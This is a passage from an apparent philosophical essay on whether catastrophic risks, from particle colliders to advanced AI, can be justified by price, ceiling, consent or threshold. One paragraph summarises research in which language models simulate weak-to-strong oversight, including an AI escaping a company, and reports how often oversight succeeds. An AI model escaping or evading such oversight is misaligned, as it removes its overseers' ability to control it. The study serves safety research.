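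The table shows the resulting bounds on the risk from running the collider for ten years, and the expected deaths if the risk were as high as each bound. The world's population was then about six billion.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon, favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| The Moon, cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

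Dar and colleagues called their bound safe and wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent points out that this is a mistake, because a risk of 1 in 50 million per ten-year run adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over 50 million runs. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the physicists described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the remark and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

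Kent accepts that the risk is zero if current theory is right, but objects to offering the bounds as sufficient reassurance without the theory. Kent asks whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was as high as the bound. A 1 in 50 million risk of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so that bound is too weak to justify running the collider.

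CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, reviewed the safety of its more powerful Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and again in 2008. The second review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), calculates that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes, and those hitting the Sun a billion. Ellis and colleagues find "no basis for any conceivable threat". Like the Brookhaven physicists, they do not compare the risk with a numerical ceiling.

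Physicists continued to conclude that colliders were safe, but their reasons changed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists said in 1999 that colliders could not make black holes, but two teams showed in 2001 that CERN's new machine might. CERN's 2003 review concluded that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. Later work added evidence from dense stars, which would have trapped any stable black holes made by cosmic rays and been destroyed by them, yet such stars still exist. These arguments strengthen the case for safety, but the history shows that experts can be confident for a reason that turns out to be wrong.

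Such mistakes limit how small a risk anyone can credibly claim. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a trillion, but one in 1,000 such arguments contains a serious error, and in those cases the risk is one in a million. The overall risk is then about one in a billion, a thousand times the calculated figure. Proving that a risk is below a very low ceiling therefore requires near-certainty that the argument is sound.

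### Kent's ceiling and Posner's price

Kent derives a ceiling from British rules on nuclear waste, which limit the annual risk of certain accidents to one in a million. Such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. A disaster that killed six billion would be about a billion times as bad, so Kent argues that its annual probability should be well below 1 in 10¹⁵. Counting the future generations that would be lost lowers the ceiling to 1 in 10²².

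These limits are extremely strict. At $10 million per life, a risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ to six billion people amounts to an expected loss of only $60 a year. Kent grants that a full cost-benefit analysis might allow more risk, because research could lead to discoveries that save many lives. But that would be an argument for accepting the risk, whereas the collider's defenders had claimed it was negligible.

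The American judge Richard Posner tried to make the comparison in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, applying one cost-benefit method to asteroids, colliders, climate change and bioterrorism (Parson 2007, *The Big One*). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. A writer for Mises Daily called this figure an unintentional proof that the method is absurd, but it is low by the standards of US agencies. It comes to $100,000 for each person then alive, a hundredth of the value those agencies usually assign to a statistical life.

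A writer for The Harvard Crimson took Posner's calculation for RHIC to mean 600 expected deaths over a decade. That corresponds to an extinction risk of 1 in 10 million, which costs $60 million at Posner's price of $600 trillion for extinction. The Harvard physicists the writer consulted all rejected the calculation. They objected to the probability, so their objection would hold even if the price were a hundred times higher.

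Some people at CERN and Brookhaven favoured an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an existing danger does not excuse adding another. The fact that everyone will die of something would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent.

The table compares these rules for two hypothetical colliders, one whose benefits exceed its ordinary costs by $1 billion and one whose benefits exceed them by $100 billion. It shows the highest extinction risk that each rule would allow over ten years.

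| Rule | $1 billion collider | $100 billion collider |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's price for extinction | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| $10 million per life | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 600,000 |
| Compton's ceiling | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Asteroid test | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Kent's ceiling, present lives only | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 100 trillion |

The two prices allow a hundred times more risk for the more valuable collider, while the ceilings make no distinction.

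### A principle or a hidden price

An economist can object that any ceiling above zero implies a price. Nobody would accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction for no benefit, so whoever chose the number must have had some benefit in mind. Compton's figure makes sense only if an atomic bomb was worth some risk. Even Kent's limit comes from rules for nuclear waste, and regulators would have no reason to tolerate that waste if nuclear power had no value.

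This explains well where ceilings come from, but not how they work once set. Under the asteroid test, a laboratory would have to refuse either collider if its risk were just over 1 in 100 million. Refusing the first implies that avoiding extinction is worth at least $100 quadrillion, and refusing the second implies at least a hundred times as much. A single price therefore can't explain why a ceiling stays the same as the benefit grows.

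A practical reason to fix the limit in advance is that people who want to run an experiment are likely to overrate its benefits. If risk were priced against those benefits, a more optimistic forecast would let them take more risk. Kent wants society to agree on limits ahead of time, with advice from experts who have no stake in the experiment. Other industries already have limits of this kind, and an airline can't exceed its limit even for an unusually valuable flight. According to Engels and colleagues, the United States requires aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours, and nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year.

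However, a ceiling can block the better of two projects. Suppose a collider of modest interest carries a risk just below the limit, and an experiment that would cure cancer carries a risk just above it. Anyone who would make an exception for the cure is weighing risk against benefit, which amounts to using a price. Those who would refuse still have to justify setting the limit at that level, and they will probably do so by appealing to what people hope to gain from the projects it allows.

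### Two per cent at a time

Häggström applies Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2% to AI in general, but Aaronson defined it more narrowly. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. This is a price because it ties the risk to a specific benefit. A person could accept a 2% risk for those answers but refuse it for a slightly better chatbot.

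Some readers took the 2% as an estimate of the danger. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had not meant it that way, but then gave about 2% as the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

A 2% ceiling for each new model would soon add up to even odds of extinction, as Häggström warns. With a probability p of extinction at each release, humanity survives n releases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of survival falls to one half when

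n = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p),

which is about 34 when p is 2%.

| Releases at a 2% risk each | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 34 | 50% |
| 100 | 87% |

At one release a month, humanity would reach a 50% chance of extinction in less than three years. To keep the total risk from 34 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700.

The table assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. If every model relies on the same safety method, and the danger depends on whether that method works, surviving the first release would be good evidence that the next is safe too. In the extreme case, the total risk stays at 2% however many models follow. Developers could not count on this, though, because each new model may be able to do things the last one could not.

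A price on risk handles repeated releases better than a ceiling on the risk of each release. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Those answers can justify the risk only once, so a developer who wanted to take another 2% risk would have to offer something more.

### Calculating a Compton constant

Engels and colleagues, including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, named the probability that people lose control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant". It may be higher than the risk of extinction, since people could lose control and survive. In May 2025 Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the constant before they release such systems. He put the chance that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90% (The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025)). He also said it is not enough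 for companies to say "we feel good about it" (PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*).

Engels and colleagues attempted a first step towards such a calculation. They had language models play games in which a weaker model tries to catch or restrain a stronger one, and used the results to predict how well a chain of increasingly capable overseers would work. For a gap in ability at which the better of two chess players would score about 91%, they predicted that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape from an AI company and 51.7% of the time in judging debates, where random guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The researchers note that the games are much simpler than real oversight and that the models were only playing roles.

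Before the nuclear test, physicists could compare energy gains with losses, and they could check collider risks against billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. AI developers have no comparable theory or natural record. Häggström puts the burden on them to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, set limits without using probabilities. As Häggström describes it, the company tested each model's abilities in hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting on its own. It rated each ability from Low to Critical, and the highest rating determined whether the company could release the model. This limit is a ceiling because it stays the same however profitable the model is. But the ratings don't measure how likely a model is to kill everyone, so someone with a 2% ceiling could not use them to check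 whether a model was below it.

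## AI developers and eight billion people: rights and consent

In an example invented by Häggström, you are in a taxi with two members of your family when a canal bridge ahead starts to open for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would decline. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had to decide in August 2025 whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Unlike the driver, who asked the passengers, Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk. Common Dreams reports a similar charge from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

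The jump is a bad bargain whether or not the driver asks. At $10 million per statistical life, a 1% risk to four people costs $400,000, which is a lot to pay to save five minutes. The example tests consent better if the jump is worth making. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. The family would probably agree to the jump, but a driver who had time to ask and didn't would still wrong them, even if the car landed safely. An AI company could wrong people in the same way, even if its gamble was worth taking.

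### Whether people have a right against risk

Most people agree that they have a right not to be killed. It is harder to say whether they also have a right not to be put at risk. Lighting a gas stove creates a slight risk of an explosion next door, and driving to work endangers every pedestrian on the route. If neighbors and pedestrians had a right against every such risk, nobody could cook or drive without their permission. But if people have rights only against harm itself, someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and hits an empty chamber has violated no right.

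Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of harm can still violate a right. Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the question in the 1980s, and Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff surveyed attempts to answer it in 2012. Small risks add up, so the obvious compromise, a right only against risks above some probability, could still permit a large total risk.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that deontologists can hardly oppose advanced AI "without hypocrisy", because they also put others at risk when they drive to work or pass on the flu. If they answer that AI is far more dangerous than driving, Decker says they have "acceded to consequentialism", the view that only results matter.

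Decker is right that an act is not wrong merely because it puts other people at risk. But caring about the size of a risk doesn't make someone a consequentialist. A deontologist can object to drunk driving and accept sober driving, even though both endanger pedestrians. A deontologist denies that a large enough benefit to some people automatically justifies endangering others.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's more developed answer starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it (Knutsson 2025, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*). Whoever creates a risk must justify it to each person who bears it. Hansson considers the risk acceptable if it is part of a fair exchange of risks and benefits that works to that person's advantage. You and I endanger each other by driving, but we are both better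 off than if neither of us could drive. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger fails this test because the stranger gets nothing in return.

AI developers could say that they offer such an exchange. Many people already find AI useful, everyone might benefit from new cures, and the developers would die too if AI caused human extinction. Because they share the risk, their position is better than the case Knutsson finds especially troubling, in which one person risks another's life to make a fortune.

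The exchange is still lopsided. Developers decide how much risk to take and stand to gain enormous wealth, while a subsistence farmer who never uses AI faces the same chance of death and has no say. The farmer might gain from a cure for malaria, but only if someone pays to deliver it. To pass Hansson's test, developers would need arrangements that made the farmer better off too, not just a forecast that AI will enrich the world on average. In later work, Hansson also asks that people have a fair share of influence over the risks they face.

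### Objections one person at a time

Contractualism, the theory that Finneron-Burns used to argue that extinction itself wrongs nobody, also requires a justification to each person and strictly forbids adding people's objections together. T. M. Scanlon illustrates this with a technician who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Freeing the technician would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* explains that contractualists would free the technician however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's loss comes close to the technician's.

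Contractualists disagree about how to measure a person's objection to a risk. On the ex ante view, which Johann Frick defended in 2015, the strength of the objection depends on how much the act worsens that person's prospects beforehand. On the ex post view, it depends on how people will end up, so if someone will almost certainly die, that person's objection counts in full, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

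Suppose an AI will either kill everyone at once or provide medicine that lets everyone live to 110. Without the AI, a 20-year-old can expect to live 60 more years and an 80-year-old eight more. With the medicine, they would live another 90 and 30 years, gains of 30 and 22 years. The table shows how each person's life expectancy changes with the risk of extinction.

| Extinction risk | 20-year-old | 80-year-old | Ex ante verdict |
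|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 years (+21) | 27 years (+19) | Go ahead: both gain |
| 40% | 54 years (−6) | 18 years (+10) | Go ahead: refusing costs the older person more |
| 50% | 45 years (−15) | 15 years (+7) | Refuse: going ahead costs the younger person more |

At a 10% risk of extinction, nobody has an ex ante objection, because the gamble improves everyone's prospects. At 40%, the 20-year-old objects, but would lose only six expected years of life from the gamble, while the 80-year-old would lose ten if it were refused. Above about 43%, the 20-year-old has the stronger objection. The test compares individual objections without adding them together, so one 80-year-old's objection could outweigh those of billions of 20-year-olds.

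Waiting for better safety raises the same difficulty. Suppose ten more years of research would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. The 20-year-old could then expect about 88 more years instead of 81, but the 80-year-old would probably die before the launch and lose 19 years, so the ex ante test favours launching now.

Few people would accept that conclusion, and contractualists have two ways to avoid it. They can give more weight to the 20-year-old, who has had much less life so far. Some also let numbers count when individual losses are similar in size, as Rethink Priorities notes. On that view, billions of people losing seven years each might outweigh one person losing 19 years, although ten minutes of football could never outweigh electric shocks.

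The ex post version looks stricter. If the 10% risk applied to each person separately, about 800 million people would certainly die. A 20-year-old among them would lose 60 years, whereas nobody would lose more than 30 if the AI were refused, so the victim's objection would seem stronger.

But an extinction risk kills either everyone or no one, and here there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, shows that with all-or-nothing dangers such as a rogue AI or an asteroid, even ex post objections have to be discounted by the probability of the harm. The 20-year-old's objection then shrinks to 10% of 60 years, or six years. Refusing the AI takes away a 90% chance of 30 extra years, which is worth 27 years, so the gamble passes this test as well.

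Curran acknowledges this difficulty with a case in which a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city, and the money that would protect them could instead save one patient, Donald, from certain death. The expected toll from the volcano is 5,000, but each resident's claim is so weak that under contractualism we should save Donald. Curran replies that a government can justify a whole programme of disaster protection, because the programme will almost certainly save somebody over many years and many hazards.

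The same reply counts against AI developers. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of killing everyone, as in the earlier example, a company that asked for approval one release at a time could say each time that death was unlikely. But 100 such releases would probably kill everyone, so the victims' objections should count at close to full strength.

Even then, the ex post version might allow a programme that saved enough lives. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of ambulances, which may break traffic rules in an emergency because this saves more lives than it takes, but not to deliver medicine for a cold. An AI that only made people richer would be like the cold medicine, while one that cured fatal diseases would have a much better case. Jones reaches a similar distinction between wealth and longer lives by a different route.

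### Compensation when nobody is left

One way to make a risk acceptable is to compensate its victims. Endörfer tells the story of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury. Airlines could pay each injured person $500,000, enough to make up for the harm, or pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards.

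Both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so they rank equally on the ex ante test. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after the accident, that the 50 cents had settled the matter. On the ex post version, air travel is acceptable even to the people it hurts, such as Jeb, as long as they receive enough after the injury.

Endörfer uses Nozick's definition of full compensation, which leaves a person no worse off than if the act had never happened. No payment can do that for the dead, and after extinction there would be no family to compensate and no court to order payment. The threat of a lawsuit would also do little to make a company more careful to avoid extinction.

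Developers could promise everyone a share of the gains if humanity survives. This would improve people's prospects before the outcome is known, but the money would go only to survivors, whom the gamble did not harm.

Imposing some risks would be wrong even with full compensation. Endörfer imagines people who point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at strangers' legs, pull the trigger once and pay for all the damage. The strangers can object to being treated this way, however much they are paid. Otherwise compensation would become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others", a phrase Endörfer quotes from the philosopher Peter Railton.

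### Asking eight billion people

In medicine, consulting someone means getting their informed consent, and any patient can refuse. Applying this standard to AI would give each of eight billion people a veto. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the probability of everyone agreeing would be e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. As Häggström explains, individual vetoes would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and would have blocked much of the technology that made the world richer. Hansson thinks anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out.

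Giving every passenger a veto works in the taxi example because there are few passengers and waiting delays them by only five minutes. In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, people also die because of the wait. A veto on AI protects people who fear it, but it doesn't help a dying patient who hopes AI will provide a cure and wants to veto the delay.

Another approach is to consider what people would agree to if asked. Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept "some risk of death in exchange for immortality", since they take risks every day for lesser pleasures. This may be true of a very small risk, but everyday risk-taking is little evidence that everyone would accept a 10% risk, and no developer can promise immortality.

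Hypothetical consent is also a poor substitute for actual consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted only while they can't ask the patient. AI developers could ask a great many people. Decker himself thinks it responsible to care about the preferences of people alive now, which is a good reason to find out what they are.

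In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström concedes that unanimous consent is too much to ask and proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent. He also wants voters to be well informed and AI risk to be a central issue in elections. AI featured in the American campaigns of 2026, but Common Dreams describes local data centres as the issue that came to dominate them, and a vote against a data centre is little evidence of what the voter thinks about extinction.

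### Choosing for people who fear risk differently

Until someone holds such a vote, a few people will choose for everyone else. They may be unusually willing to gamble, and the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that they should not impose that attitude on others. In Buchak's theory, two rational people can agree on every probability and every utility and still disagree about a gamble, because one of them gives more weight to the worst outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

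u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of the better outcome counts as only 25%.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the rule Buchak draws from this: when you choose for someone else, you should use that person's attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak suggests that the limit of reasonable caution is close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, which makes r(½) equal to 1/6.

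Applied to the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old, this gives the following risk cutoffs if death has a value of zero and each year of life counts equally. The last row assumes a smooth curve, r(p) = p^2.585, that passes through Buchak's figure.

| Attitude to risk | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, r(p) = p | 33% | 73% |
| Cautious, r(p) = p² | 18% | 48% |
| Near Buchak's limit | 15% | 40% |

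Caution cuts the younger person's limit by more than half. A developer who accepted a 30% risk based on expected years of life would break Buchak's rule, unless the world's 20-year-olds had said they felt the same way about the risk. But even the limit in the most cautious row is far higher than most people would probably tolerate. Someone who refuses a 5% risk on these terms must care about something besides their own years of life, such as the survival of their children or of humanity.

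Buchak extends the rule to future generations, whose attitudes nobody can know, and concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has shown that such caution can favour extinction, even though it seems to count against risking it. Humanity's survival is itself a gamble because the future might contain terrible suffering, so a sufficiently cautious person who wants to maximise total welfare might prefer that humanity die out voluntarily. Pettigrew offers this as a reason to distrust such reasoning, not as a recommendation.

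Mogensen thinks the rule cannot reach that far, because respect for people's attitudes requires looking at each person's own prospects before adding anything up. In his example, two people called Afryea and Beom-seok hold shares in a lottery with 100 tickets, and someone else must choose between two ways of dividing the prizes:

| Ticket drawn | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok nothing | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok nothing |
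| 90–99 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m |
| 100 | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok nothing |

The two divisions produce the same pair of prizes whichever ticket comes up, so a planner who cares only about total welfare has no reason to prefer either. But Afryea likes the certainty of $1 million and Beom-seok likes the chance at $5 million, so both prefer the second division, and choosing the first would disregard what they both want.

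People who may never exist have no prospects of this kind, because they have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. Mogensen compares asking for that level to asking for the temperature of logic. Buchak's rule can therefore require AI developers to be cautious with the lives of people alive today, but it gives no reason to be more or less cautious for the sake of later generations.

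### What the polls asked

Pollsters can find out what some living people want. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement does not define "strong" or specify which public must agree.

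A few days earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had published a survey of 2,000 American adults. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, shows that the survey described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and listed what such systems might do. The report classed 64% of adults as "not bought in"; 30% said nobody should ever develop this technology, and the rest of this group wanted proof first that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16% were "bought in", meaning they favoured developing it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and that is too few to count as strong buy-in under any definition.

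Of the respondents, 58% said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. Among those who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored badly. This difference matters because consent is supposed to be informed.

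More recent polls also find majorities for caution, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In June 2026, pollsters asked 1,007 likely US voters from online panels whether they agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. People tend to agree with poll statements, so the institute's forced choices are more informative. 63% preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the ban to mandatory safety standards.

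In September, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. That month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave American adults four options for the pace of development; 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Whoever wrote the options in a referendum would therefore have a lot of influence over the result.

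When Australian researchers surveyed 933 Australians about how safe AI should be, 94% expected it to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (UQ News, 2026). Flying kills about 150 people a year. An extinction risk with the same expected toll would be about 1 in 53 million a year. The researchers say expert estimates put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times above the aviation standard. At 4,000 times, the expected toll would be 600,000 deaths a year, or a 1 in 13,000 annual chance of extinction. The respondents were probably thinking of aviation's reputation for safety, not these numbers.

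None of these questions was about whether people would accept a stated probability of extinction in exchange for a stated benefit. The answers are good evidence that the American public has not agreed to the present race, but we cannot tell from them what risk it would accept. American adults are also only about 3% of humanity.

### Children and dissenters

Even a well-informed worldwide vote would exclude the roughly three in ten people who are under 18, and they have the most to lose. Parents can consent to an operation on a sick child because they are deciding for the child's sake, but voters decide partly for their own sake. In the example above, an 80-year-old who considered only their own life expectancy would vote for a 40% extinction risk that leaves a 20-year-old worse off, and a healthy five-year-old has even more years to lose. Giving parents extra votes to cast for their children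 would help only if parents set aside their own hopes of a longer life.

Elections normally protect the losing side by giving it another chance. A government can repeal a bad tax, and people who hate their country's laws can sometimes move to another. Nobody can reverse or escape extinction, so the usual reasons for accepting a majority's decision are much weaker here. Requiring two-thirds or nine-tenths of the vote would leave fewer dissenters, but they would face the same danger.

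A majority has some claim to decide, because going ahead and holding back both affect everyone. If 70% of people wanted the AI for its cures, a ban would let the other 30% decide how long the majority live. A vote may be the fairest way to settle that dispute, unless people have a right not to be exposed to the risk. Only the person who holds such a right can give it up. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if most of the ward votes for it, and two passengers in a taxi cannot agree to the jump on behalf of the third.

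## Nuclear deterrence and the promise of AI: whether large benefits can override a prohibition

Two passengers cannot give up a third's right, but many philosophers think a right can be overridden when enough is at stake, even if nobody has given it up. They argued about this throughout the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each practiced deterrence, trying to prevent a nuclear attack by threatening to respond in kind. Deterrence put most of the world at risk for the sake of peace and independence. AI developers also put everyone at risk, but for the sake of cures and wealth.

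### The Cold War dispute

The journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The fate of the Earth* (1982) that once we learn that a nuclear war might cause extinction, "we have no right to gamble". The probability may be small, but to Schell the stake is infinite in human terms, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that we should treat a possible extinction as morally the same as a certain one.

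As the example of the doctor's three drugs showed, infinite stakes can't guide a choice when every option carries some risk, and giving up nuclear weapons was risky too. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka (1987) describes a superpower that sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable protection against a nuclear attack, or against nuclear blackmail that could let its rival dominate the world. Carrying out the threat would be wrong, since it would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka still thinks it can be right to form the intention to retaliate, because utilitarian considerations override other moral ones when a very large number of lives depend on the choice.

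Kavka then narrows this principle to make it more plausible. It applies only when great harm is at stake, when people will probably suffer serious injustice unless someone acts, and when acting carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. Deterrence arguably met these conditions, but the promise of AI fits them badly, because dying of cancer or old age, though terrible, is not usually an injustice. Kavka also finds it highly questionable to do one person a serious injustice to benefit others. A developer could use the narrower principle to defend building a risky AI to stop a tyrant from conquering the world with AI, but not to defend building one for its cures alone.

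The political philosopher Michael Walzer set stricter conditions in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that a country may violate the rights of innocent people in a "supreme emergency", a phrase of Winston Churchill's. The danger must be unusual and horrifying, such as a Nazi victory, and it must be close, with no other means of resistance left. Walzer thinks Britain met these conditions from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when bombing German cities seemed the only way to strike back. He condemns the raids Britain carried out long after the emergency had passed.

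Churchill had already spoken of a "supreme emergency" before the danger was close. In April 1940 Britain mined the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's iron ore, and Germany invaded Norway the next day. Walzer judges the mining wrong because Britain was seeking a quick victory rather than trying to avoid defeat. Even a just cause did not entitle it to endanger people who had chosen to stay out of the war. Most of the world's people are similarly uninvolved in the race to build AI.

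A developer might still claim an emergency because a rival is about to build a more dangerous AI. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a principle allowing emergency exceptions must be neutral, so that our enemies could use it too. If so, two developers could each cite the other's progress as the emergency that justifies their own, and both would speed up.

### Risking a wrong

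Many critics of deterrence, especially religious ones, argued that if it is wrong to destroy a city, it is also wrong to intend to destroy one if attacked. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) also opposes nuclear weapons but rejects this argument.

McMahan imagines two countries that face the same nuclear enemy. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have moral doubts, so they deliberately leave open whether they would retaliate. Their threat is less convincing, which makes an attack more likely, and if attacked they might well retaliate. Overall, they are more likely than Sinceria's leaders to use their weapons. Yet if deterrence is wrong because of the intention to retaliate, only Sinceria's leaders are doing wrong, which McMahan finds absurd.

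McMahan proposes instead that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing what it would be wrong to do. This principle suits AI much better than one about intentions, because no developer intends to kill everyone. McMahan also allows that the principle may be overridden if abandoning deterrence would have "very much worse" expected consequences than keeping it.

An absolute ban would imply that maintaining a successful deterrent is as wrong as using the weapons, and even people who seemed to accept the ban did not act as if they believed that. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops declared that a deterrent is immoral if it rests on any intention to kill innocent people, but they still gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance" and did not call for unilateral disarmament. Schell's view has a similar flaw. He equates possible extinction with certain extinction, which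 makes taking a one-in-a-billion risk as wrong as deliberately ending humanity.

### Where a constraint gives way

According to threshold deontology, a moral constraint can be overridden when respecting it would have bad enough consequences. Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on what we may do to people, even for a good result, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he left open whether we may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that we may. In his view, it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save a few others, but not to prevent a nuclear war. Shelly Kagan, in *Normative Ethics* (1998), calls people who accept such thresholds moderate deontologists, and notes that the threshold can vary with the harm the act inflicts. For example, saving one life might justify breaking a bystander's arm but not killing the bystander.

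The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina turned thresholds into formulas in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010) so that cost-benefit analysis could include moral constraints. In the simplest versions, the good an act does must exceed the harm by a fixed amount or be at least a certain multiple of it. A formula can also combine these two requirements or exclude some kinds of benefit.

Requiring benefits to exceed harms by a fixed amount makes almost no difference when the harm is extinction. Suppose an AI will either save all 8 billion people from ageing and disease or kill them all. If a life saved counts the same as a life taken, expected lives saved exceed expected lives taken whenever the risk of extinction is below 50%. Requiring a surplus of a million lives lowers that limit only to 49.99%. To matter at this scale, a constraint has to require that expected lives saved be some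 multiple of expected lives taken.

The best-known objection to thresholds comes from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander. Hurd (2018) explains in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* that Alexander worries thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", added to save deontology from devastating counterexamples and unrelated to the rest of the theory. If the reason not to kill one person is that people aren't there to be used for others' benefit, it is hard to see why benefiting 1,000 others would justify the killing when benefiting 999 would not.

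A threshold also has the disturbing implication that putting one more person in danger can make it permissible to kill an innocent person. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 hostages are about to die. Killing an innocent person to save them would be wrong, but it would become permissible if a postman walked into the building and became the thousandth hostage. Someone who wanted the killing to go ahead could even send the postman in to make it permissible.

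Defenders reply that an imprecise boundary can still be real. Nobody can say exactly how many stones make a heap, but three are too few and 1,000 are plenty. They can also say that the case for killing grows steadily with each hostage, so the act is only just wrong at 999 and only just permitted at 1,000. Similarly, one vote can decide an election without counting for more than any other vote. This makes the jump less mysterious, though a person would still be killed because of the postman.

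The philosopher Tyler Cook responds to the charge that thresholds are arbitrary by proposing to locate them democratically, through people's commonsense moral intuitions. That would give a threshold some basis outside the theory, but these intuitions can leave a very wide range. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) gives two typical examples: a surgeon may not take one person's organs to save three others, but it may be acceptable to kill one person to save a million. A threshold anywhere above three lives saved per person killed, up to a million, fits both.

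### Whether higher incomes count

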